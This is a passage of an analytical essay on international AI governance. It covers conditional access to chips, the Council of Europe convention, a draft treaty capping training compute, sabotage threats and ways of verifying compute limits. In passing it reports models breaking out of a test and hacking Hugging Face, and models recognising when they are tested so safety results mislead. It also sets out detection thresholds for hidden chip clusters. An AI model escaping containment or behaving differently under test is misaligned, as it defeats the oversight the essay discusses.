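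Using that influence would hurt European companies that rely on Chinese models. Zhang Ying reports that Siemens is integrating Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software, and that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% by moving to DeepSeek. European companies turned to these models partly because they distrusted American suppliers after June 2026. Banning a non-compliant Chinese model would push them back towards those American suppliers.

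### When would a holdout join?

Suppose full access to chips, models and markets is worth 10 to a holdout, and complying with the safety rules reduces that value by 4. Joining leaves the holdout with 6, so conditional access can succeed only if what it can get elsewhere is worth less than 6.

| Share of access available elsewhere | Cost of exclusion | Value of staying out | Value of joining | Choice |
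|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 6 | Joins |
| 60% | 4 | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| 70% | 3 | 7 | 6 | Stays out |

The holdout joins only if it would lose more from exclusion than from compliance. A fairly small change in what it can get elsewhere reverses the decision, so the suppliers must act together. If it can already get 50% of the value of access elsewhere, a single supplier that provides another 20% can keep it out of the agreement by selling to it despite the restrictions. That supplier collects all the revenue from the sale, while every country shares the added danger. Trager and colleagues' rule that certified states must enforce the restrictions is meant to counter the temptation to sell.

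Benefit-sharing can offset some leakage. If membership brought an extra 2, joining would be worth 8, and even the holdout with a 70% alternative would join.

The calculation also depends on the holdout believing the offer. If it can get 50% elsewhere and thinks the suppliers may keep it out even after it complies, joining is worthwhile only if it is more than 80% sure they will let it in. American chip policy has changed several times since 2025, so Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt such a promise.

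Suppliers also have much more leverage over chips than over models. Few countries can make advanced chips or the machines for producing them. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that cheap Chinese open-weight models with near-frontier performance were already widely used across the American economy. A country that lost access to the best American models could download one of these the same day. Conditions on chips, and on entry to large markets, are therefore more likely to work than conditions on models.

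### Three difficult cases

A state with its own chips can reject the offer. Huawei's chips are worse than Nvidia's, but they raise the share of computing power that China can get without foreign help, and that share will probably grow. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports. The United States could still try attaching safety conditions to sales it already permits. When it allowed exports of the H200, it could have asked buyers for a published safety framework and outside testing instead of a share of the revenue. Chinese officials might have refused, but other countries would then at least have had some evidence of who was blocking shared safeguards.

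A developer that serves only domestic customers or a defence ministry has no foreign market to lose. Conditions on chips can still affect it if it depends on imported ones. Trager and colleagues' import rule could also put pressure on its government, because the country's car makers might lose foreign customers if they used the developer's AI. This pressure on governments is the strongest reason to certify states instead of companies, although the proposal deliberately excludes military AI.

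The Montreal Protocol suggests that this import rule would be very hard to apply. Its members considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, and concluded in 1993 that a ban wasn't feasible. The use of an AI model would be even harder to detect, because chemicals sometimes leave traces, but a customs officer couldn't tell from a car door whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to help design the hinge. Banning sales of the AI service itself is much more practical, but it wouldn't affect a developer that sells only in its own country.

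A poor state may see the system as a cartel in which rich countries keep the best technology and ask everyone else to behave, even though in theory it is the easiest country to persuade. It probably has no frontier developer to regulate, so it would give up little by joining, especially if the international body did the monitoring. But Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit-sharing to push weaker ones into policies against their interests, and Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, see the same imbalances in how countries develop and govern AI. Such a state might reasonably prefer a free Chinese model with no conditions.

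The ozone agreement handled this better than most. Since 1990, tightening its controls by vote has required majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the two groups have equal seats on the committee that runs the fund. O'Keefe similarly thinks that recipient countries should take the lead in deciding which benefits they want. Offering them a finished package would be quicker, but they could justifiably object that nobody had consulted them.

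### Trade law and legitimacy

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid discrimination between trading partners, so an excluded country could challenge a certification scheme. Trager and colleagues think a well-designed scheme would survive such a challenge. Members may restrict trade where necessary to protect life or health, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism as safety. A WTO panel would consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade and whether a less restrictive alternative exists. A broad ban on goods designed with uncertified AI would be harder to justify under that test than a ban on a dangerous model.

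The best precedent is a 1990s US ban on shrimp imports from countries that didn't require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States had applied the ban. It had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others, and had effectively insisted on its own methods. The United States then agreed to accept programmes "comparable in effectiveness", offered technical help and tried to negotiate. Malaysia challenged the revised policy and lost in 2001.

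A government that wants to keep a rival out can also rely on the WTO's exception for essential security interests. The United States insists that each country decides for itself when the exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. This dispute may have little practical effect. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing it.

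Trade law is therefore a weak obstacle to conditional access, but the shrimp case is still a good guide to making a scheme legitimate. If certification required every country to copy California's statute or the European code, China would probably dismiss it as foreign control. A scheme that accepted equally effective safeguards could certify Chinese rules on catastrophic risk, once China had written them and outsiders could check that its developers complied.

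## Treaties to limit frontier AI development

A country could meet every condition for access to chips and markets and still let its companies build ever more powerful models. A treaty limiting development would go further, because its limits would apply no matter how good a member's safeguards were.

A treaty also puts the duty on governments. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause by publishing a new policy, and the Bletchley Declaration put no duty on any developer. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state must carry out its treaties in good faith and can't use its own laws as an excuse for breaking them. A government that joined a training limit would therefore have to impose it on all its developers, including those that never promised anything, which would close the coverage gap inside member states. But a treaty doesn't bind states that haven't joined,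 and no international police force makes members comply.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The first binding international treaty on AI is the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Parties to the treaty must ensure that public authorities, and companies working for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

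The duty is looser for other private companies. A member must "address risks and impacts" from their activities, but it can either apply the convention's principles to those companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, while the EU says it will apply the principles through its AI Act. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that unclear rules are especially risky when private companies develop and deploy so much AI.

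Members don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it doesn't cover national defence at all. Opinio Juris calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption", which is slightly too strong because those activities must still comply with international law.

The convention's most important exemption for frontier AI covers research and development on systems not yet available for use. The exemption doesn't apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore cover the test in which OpenAI's models broke out and hacked Hugging Face, but it would not cover even an enormous training run that stayed on the developer's own computers.

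The convention isn't in force either. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to LexBlog. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States but not China. Only the EU, which isn't a member state, had ratified it, so it still needed four more ratifications, including all three from member states.

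### What the UN and China have set up

In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who, according to the United Nations, serve independently of any government or company. All 193 member states can discuss the panel's findings at the Global Dialogue.

The panel warned in its first report that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities (IISD). At the report's launch in July 2026, the UN Secretary-General told governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). Delegations from 163 countries then met in Geneva for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where recurring themes included unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). But the Dialogue's mandate is to discuss cooperation and share good practice,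 so it can't set a limit on AI development (Digital Watch, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*). The next session is in New York in May 2027 (Fudan University).

A scientific panel can still lead to a treaty. Governments founded the UN's climate panel in 1988, signed a framework convention in 1992 and agreed the first binding emission targets in Kyoto in 1997. If limits on AI development also took nine years, starting from 2025, governments would agree them in 2034.

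The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, does not limit what its members may build, and neither it nor the two UN bodies can stop a training run.

### The fullest draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with current methods.

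The draft's main limit is on training compute. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need advance approval, and the developer may use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present and agree in writing. Existing models may receive at most 10^23 operations of further training.

| Project | Does the draft allow it? |
|---|---|
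| A university trains a small model with 5 × 10^21 operations | Yes, without approval |
| A start-up trains a general-purpose model with 10^23 operations | Only if the American and Chinese inspectors both agree |
| A developer trains a new model on the scale of Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24 operations) | No |
| A developer gives an existing model another 2 × 10^23 operations of training | No |
| A car maker trains self-driving software with 3 × 10^24 operations | Only under a special exemption |
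| A bank uses an existing model to answer customers | Yes, though any large group of chips must be in a monitored data centre |

The ceiling is very low by current standards, since xAI used perhaps 500 times as much compute to train Grok 4. Developers would have to stop at the ceiling, whereas the certification scheme by Trager and colleagues would let them pass the same threshold with a licence.

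To make secret training harder, members would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any individuals. On optimistic assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Companies could keep their large data centres and continue running existing models, and factories could keep making chips under supervision.

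### Why the draft restricts research

A compute limit weakens as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would have to approve it. By then, a developer that stayed just under the ceiling could build a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations today.

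The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, let developers train on scattered groups of chips, or produce better AI chips. It encourages research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling.

Research that advances frontier AI could be very hard to separate from harmless research. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from a 2017 paper on machine translation. Translation looks like a specific use, so a regulator might well have approved the project. Yet Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A ban that spared ordinary science could miss the next such discovery, and broadening it to catch that discovery would restrict a great deal of harmless work. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they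 are probably right that a long halt can't work without such restrictions.

### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would govern the treaty. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others later. It would decide by consensus and could veto decisions made by a technical body that ran the system day to day. The head of that body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

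Consensus protects both countries from being outvoted, but it also lets either one block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it has broken the treaty. To compensate, the draft lets any member act against a violation without waiting for the council, which reviews the action afterwards. Enforcement between the two largest members would therefore depend on what action each was willing to take against the other.

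Other members would have much less protection, because the council's members could amend the treaty for everyone by agreement among themselves. Brazil, for example, might join under one ceiling and later be bound by a lower one that it had no vote on.

### Red lines and the UN-centred alternative

Some campaigners want governments to agree on a short list of red lines before they attempt anything like this. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. That deadline is now weeks away, and the closest thing to an agreement is the undefined "minimum guardrails" from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen.

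At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from rival countries, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, proposed a list of red lines for AI. They said no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The other red lines covered seeking power, helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks autonomously, and deceiving its creators.

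A red line is defined by the danger itself, so it should stay relevant longer than a threshold based on the number of operations. It also leaves most AI development unrestricted. But it can be hard to tell when a model has crossed one. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro completed some of the simulated attacks in the British tests, but the testers had told it to attack and nobody lost any money. Moonshot could reasonably deny that this counted as carrying out serious cyberattacks. If governments decided that it did, they would be too late to contain the model, because its weights are public.

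Scher and colleagues say they would also prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can predict these confidently before training, whereas a developer can calculate the number of training operations in advance. Red lines therefore work best for conduct that governments can recognise without testing a model. For instance, the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons bans their use and transfer, and a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be similar.

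The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) starts with institutions instead, proposing a system centred on the United Nations, with widely accepted standards and fair representation for countries at every level of development. A two-member council would be hard to reconcile with this proposal. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax and many other organisations.

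The same paper argues that export controls "have not effectively restricted the proliferation of AI" and may weaken the countries that impose them. Under the draft treaty, China would have to help enforce such controls against everyone outside the treaty. China could conceivably agree to this, since governments seem to object less to supplier groups once they belong to them. It denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory for years, but joined it in 1992 and joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004.

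### How members could leave

Even a government that wants a limit today may want to leave the agreement later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys how earlier treaties on weapons and the environment ended. None of those treaties sets out criteria for deciding that it has achieved its purpose. Their terms for ending mainly cover members that want to leave before then.

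| Treaty | Notice a member must give | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many members don't recognise |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
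| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody left, but the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme |
| New START, 2010 | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 without withdrawing, and the treaty has since expired |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year | The United States has left twice |

A notice period helps only when a government leaves a treaty openly. As Russia and the Soviet Union show, a government can also break a treaty secretly or stop taking part without giving notice.

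Finke recommends that an AI treaty require four months' notice before withdrawing. He considers a scenario in which NATO's members and China have signed, and a country outside the treaty gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. He thinks the members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that country. The fastest planned construction time for a frontier data centre of about a gigawatt is 12 months, but one company has finished a frontier facility in about four, so he bases the notice period on the shorter time. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, roughly a quarter had notice periods shorter than four months.

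This reasoning depends on a high ceiling, because construction times matter less as the ceiling falls. Finke assumes a ceiling of roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. Under the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, an outsider wouldn't need to build anything so large. At a less optimistic training speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about a month. They would draw about 1.4 megawatts, which many existing data centres could supply. Four months' notice would then not keep the members ahead.

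A short notice period lets members leave quickly to respond to a state outside the treaty, but it gives them less warning if another member decides to race. Scher and colleagues worry more about a member racing, so their proposed treaty would require 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state would have to hand over its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. Even after leaving, it could face sabotage or attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

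The clause makes the right to withdraw nominal. A government that wanted to leave to build more powerful AI would be unlikely to give up its chips first, so the clause would mostly restrain countries too weak to ignore it. It might also deter some of them from joining.

### When the limit should end

The members also need a way to raise the limit once AI is safer. Finke thinks the condition for raising it should above all be accurate, meaning that it tracks the real danger even when companies with money at stake try to meet it without reducing the danger.

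Accurate conditions for lifting a treaty's limit on AI are hard to write. In one experiment, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the challenge opened to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have lifted the limit too early. Counting accidents is easier, but a few years without accidents under the limit are weak evidence that AI would be safe without it, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose.

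Finke would therefore settle the conditions later. The limit would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out what should replace it. If the members couldn't agree on its proposals, they could extend the treaty for two more years or end it. He compares this with the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed governments to research on the ozone layer before they had agreed to cut the chemicals that deplete it.

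Finke's plan and the draft by Scher and colleagues differ most in what happens when the members disagree. The draft has no end date and needs consensus to loosen the rules, so either the United States or China could keep the limit in place indefinitely. Under Finke's plan, the limit expires unless the members agree to keep it. People who think the main danger is superintelligence will prefer the draft's default, but a government that is unsure may sign only a treaty that expires by default.

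Finke assumes an American lead of about seven months over China, and thinks a larger lead would favour accurate conditions over easily verified ones. Recent estimates of China's lag in hacking run from four to seven months, so his assumption is at the high end. With a shorter lead, governments would probably insist on simpler conditions that a rival couldn't dispute.

### Pressure and sanctions against a state that refuses

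Under the draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Non-members could still rent computing power in monitored data centres, unless members decided to stop that too. China would object to Taiwan, the home of TSMC, joining as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements, under which it accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

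If a country outside the treaty kept developing frontier AI, the members could restrict its trade, freeze its assets and refuse visas to its officials. Sanctions have a mixed record. They helped persuade Iran to accept limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, though the United States abandoned that deal in 2018. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006 and has still built dozens of nuclear weapons. Sanctions tend to work better against governments that want to trade, and most countries that can afford frontier AI want to trade.

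Sanctions also depend on the major powers staying united. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. If the United States and China both wanted sanctions on a third country, they would have a good chance of getting them, but either could veto UN sanctions on itself.

### Threatening sabotage

As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it couldn't use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation.

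A country that never signed the treaty has made no such promise. The UN Charter generally forbids the use of force, but recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model isn't an armed attack, and most lawyers who accept self-defence before an attack require the attack to be imminent. The Charter also overrides other treaties, so the treaty's members couldn't legalise a strike on a non-member by agreeing to it among themselves.

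Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that threats of this kind could restrain the great powers even without a treaty. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, so no state would gain by trying. The rivals could start with spying and secret cyberattacks, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building data centres away from cities, so that physical attacks on them would kill fewer people.

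The idea has some strengths. It needs no inspectors or signatures, and a threat doesn't have to be certain to make a government hesitate to spend tens of billions of dollars on a data centre. Secret sabotage also needn't start a war. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 without starting one.

Escalation is still a serious problem. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. If China bombed a data centre in Texas, an American president would be under enormous pressure to retaliate, and might doubt that China would stop at one attack. The benefit of a strike could also be temporary. Iraq expanded its secret nuclear programme after the 1981 raid, and a developer can keep copies of a model's weights in another building.

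The attacker also has to know when to act. Under mutual assured destruction, a government retaliates after an unmistakable attack. Here it has to strike before the dangerous model exists, when the training run may look much like an ordinary commercial one from outside. A treaty would help by setting a clear compute threshold, but crossing 10^24 operations is poor evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, since dozens of harmless models have already done so. Governments would argue about any trigger more closely tied to the danger.

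Governments might not have long to argue over a suspected violation. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but aren't sure about one with 1,000. The draft treaty gives an accused government five days to explain itself, but the larger data centre could pass the ceiling on training compute in about three.

Sabotage is therefore a poor substitute for an agreement. It is most plausible against a large, obvious project in a country that has refused to talk, after sanctions have failed. Between the United States and China, the threat of sabotage could make a crisis more likely, because each would have a reason to hide its data centres or to strike before it was sure.

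### The case for and against a halt

Supporters of a halt argue that the risk is too large to accept. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that governments don't accept anywhere near that level of risk from nuclear power stations. Developers say they can't slow down alone, so only an agreement can give them time to make their systems controllable. Supporters also argue that, unlike extinction, a halt could be reversed if it turned out to be unnecessary.

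Opponents reply that delay also kills people if better AI would have found cures sooner. The two sides disagree about how much a halt would reduce the risk of extinction and how many deaths faster AI would prevent. As a rough calculation, if a ten-year halt cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, it would save about 410 million lives on average, counting only people alive today. Roughly 620 million people die in a decade, so faster AI would have to prevent two-thirds of those deaths to make the halt a mistake. If the halt cut the risk by only one percentage point, faster AI would have to prevent only 13% of those deaths.

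These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out a great deal, including future generations, which would strengthen the case for a halt, and the ways AI could improve people's lives, which would weaken it. Still, it suggests that whether the risk is 10% matters less than how much of it a halt would remove, and nobody has good evidence on that. Ten years without new models might achieve fairly little if researchers need the most advanced models to learn how to control them. Scher and colleagues answer that researchers would then have to build the dangerous models to study them.

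They also limit the losses by keeping existing models available and allowing exemptions for medicine and similar uses. This answers only part of the objection, because patients would still miss out on whatever a much better general-purpose model might have discovered.

Another worry is that officials could abuse the powers the draft gives them. It would let two governments monitor the world's AI chips, question researchers and place auditors inside companies, and one of those governments already represses dissent on a vast scale. Scher and colleagues concede this risk but think the alternative is worse, because a race might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That argument is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, since anyone else would be accepting the surveillance for very little benefit.

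A higher cap, with no research ban, would be less burdensome and less intrusive. Governments could set it just above today's largest training runs to stop further growth. This would slow developers but not stop them, because they could still improve their methods, and the cap would need replacing within a few years. It may still give governments enough time to strengthen cyber defences or negotiate a better agreement.

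The case for the full draft is also partly out of date. The draft focuses on training because, as of August 2025, running existing models didn't seem to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Developers now delegate a growing share of their research to their models. Scher and colleagues warned that in this situation a treaty would also have to control how people use existing models, which would be far more intrusive.

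### Are two powers enough to begin?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They expect most other countries to join once the two agree.

A treaty between the United States and China could plausibly limit the very largest training runs. The two countries have most of the computing power behind frontier systems, and two governments can negotiate much more easily than 193. They could agree on a high cap and spend the following years bringing in other countries.

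A low ceiling is different because many others can already reach it. Renting 1,000 H100s for a month, at perhaps $2 an hour each, costs about $1.4 million. Hundreds of companies and universities could afford that, including some in Paris and Abu Dhabi. Governments in dozens of countries would need to actively enforce a US-China agreement at 10^24 operations almost from its first day, despite having had no say in its terms.

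Neither the United States nor China has sought this role. Trump has publicly rejected global control of AI, and China's diplomats have focused on an organisation open to many countries. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. These would also give each government some practice at finding out what the other is doing, which it would need to be able to do before it could safely stop development.

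## Checking whether a rival keeps an agreement

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification as processes or tools that give a government greater confidence that others are following an agreement's rules, usually by detecting violations. The definition refers to confidence because nobody can prove that a country the size of China contains no hidden computers.

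Verification matters most between parties that distrust each other's safety culture. If American officials believed that Chinese developers would delay a dangerous model anyway, they could accept a fairly vague promise. Without that belief, a limit that nobody checks mostly restrains the honest party. Better evidence about rivals would also help companies like Anthropic, whose conditional commitments depend on such evidence.

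### Detecting a breach, attributing it and stopping it

Suppose foreign inspectors find 5,000 undeclared AI chips in a warehouse outside Chengdu, with records of a prohibited training run. They have detected a breach, but they still need to find out whether the owner, a customer or the Chinese government ordered the run, and then somebody has to stop it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), separates checking compliance from enforcing it. The nuclear system does the same, with the IAEA inspecting and governments enforcing. In 2011, the IAEA concluded that a building Israel had bombed in Syria was very likely a secret reactor. It reported Syria to the UN Security Council, which took no action.

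Requiring governments to report breaches could help identify who was responsible. The Chinese government would normally notice a suspicious warehouse in China before foreigners did, so if it reported the warehouse first, it probably wasn't responsible for it. Silence is harder to interpret, because a negligent government and a guilty one would both stay silent. When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest responding gradually. Inspectors would ask for an explanation and investigate further before demanding more intrusive checks or a temporary pause, and members might then impose partial penalties.

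### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims that inspectors would have to check:

- The owners of declared chips described their use accurately.
- That use complied with the rules.
- The declared data centres did no undeclared work on the side.
- Nobody has a large hidden stock of chips somewhere else.

A violator needs to defeat only the weakest of these checks. Even perfect monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if nobody looks for hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that they concentrate on monitoring known chips and give less attention to tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

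The RAND scheme has six "layers", each a set of similar methods that could in principle check all four claims by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a trustworthy record of what it ran | No; existing versions are probably hackable, and some chips would need replacing |
| Network taps | A device copies the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | No; the devices and the analysis need development |
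| Sensors outside the chips | Power use and similar signals show whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | No; the methods still have unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches through a protected channel | Yes |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Yes |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Yes |

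Inspectors could also start work now, if governments let them in. They would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. Scher and Thiergart compare this with a more technical method, which locates a chip by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. This method needs no site visits, but it fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip.

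Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart describe need years of research before they can be used. One of the quicker ones to develop is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its activity, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. They thought developers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

Inspectors could check declared work by repeating a random part of it and seeing whether they get the same result. They would need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham use a meter outside the chips to tell training from ordinary use by how the power draw varies over time, though they tested the method on simulated data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without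 Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. Neither method finds undeclared chips.

Small errors also matter in a very large data centre. If sensors can measure the activity of 100,000 chips only to within 5%, they could miss the work of 5,000 chips. At the speed assumed below, those chips would perform 10^25 operations in about two months. Sensors alone could therefore be much more useful for checking a high limit on computation than a low one.

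People may reveal what the instruments miss, because a large project needs researchers, cooling technicians and hardware suppliers, any of whom might talk. Rewards for them could be modelled on the American securities regulator's whistleblower programme, which pays 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. But human sources can take a long time to appear. Western governments properly understood the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, 14 years after the convention banning such weapons took effect.

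### How the limit decides what inspectors must find

If each chip trains at the same speed as before, 40% of a capacity of 10^15 operations a second, 100,000 chips reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A hidden stock of 1,000 chips would need about 8 years to reach 10^26, but only about 29 days to reach 10^24.

| Limit (operations) | Time for 100,000 chips | Time for 1,000 chips | Chips that could break the limit within a year |
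|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 29 days | 80 |
| 10^25 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 800 |
| 10^26 | 29 days | 8 years | 8,000 |
| 10^27 | 9.5 months | 79 years | 80,000 |

Each time governments lower the limit by a factor of ten, inspectors have to find a hidden stock one-tenth as large.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A facility that size has far more cooling equipment than its building would normally need. With 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre shipping container. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every example above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Satellites could therefore comfortably enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but 10^26 is about the lowest they can enforce, and 10^24 is far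 too low.

Sales records help, but they leave a large gap. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect much of the rest to be traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. 1% of those could perform 10^26 operations in under ten months. They conclude that nobody can completely rule out a deliberately hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

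Electricity data could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, and do so day and night, which is unusual for a business. Utilities already find secret loads of this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from the grid, at perhaps 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility compared the power entering each part of the network with the power its meters recorded, and cut the thefts by over 80%.

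Chips are harder to find on the premises of a business that already uses a lot of power, so Parshall would send inspectors to randomly chosen sites of this kind. For a 95% chance of finding at least one 16-chip site within two years, they would need to make about 2,600 visits a year under a limit of 10^26 and 24,000 under a limit of 10^25. A violator needs fewer sites to break a lower limit, so each random visit is less likely to find one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10^24, which a violator could break with only two sites. By the same method, policing that limit would take about 91,000 visits a year. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

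Those figures favour the inspectors, because Parshall assumes that they recognise the chips whenever they visit the right place, that the site uses the public grid and that the meter readings are genuine. The last assumption is reasonable when the American government is looking for a private violator in Ohio, but a government hiding its own project could falsify the readings. Grid monitoring therefore mainly helps a government police its own territory, and its rivals would still need a way to check the data.

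### What compute checks miss

A count of operations is a poor guide to a model's abilities, as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 showed, and it doesn't measure how carefully the developer handles the model. It also misses anyone who steals or downloads a finished model. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The RAND scheme covers uses of thousands of chips for months, so it would mostly miss a small group running a stolen model.

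If an agreement required safeguards instead of a limit on training, inspectors would have to check that a developer had run the promised tests on the model it actually released. Some chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets an outsider run an agreed test without seeing the model's weights. Britain's AISI has tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But existing chips may not withstand an attack by a determined state. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so even an honest test of the right model can give a misleading result.

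Chip monitoring also relies on large training runs needing large, visible clusters of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this could change within a decade if developers learn to spread frontier training over many distant sites. Stricter rules on which clusters owners must declare would help for a while, but they would also bring more universities and small companies under inspection.

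### Checking limits on research

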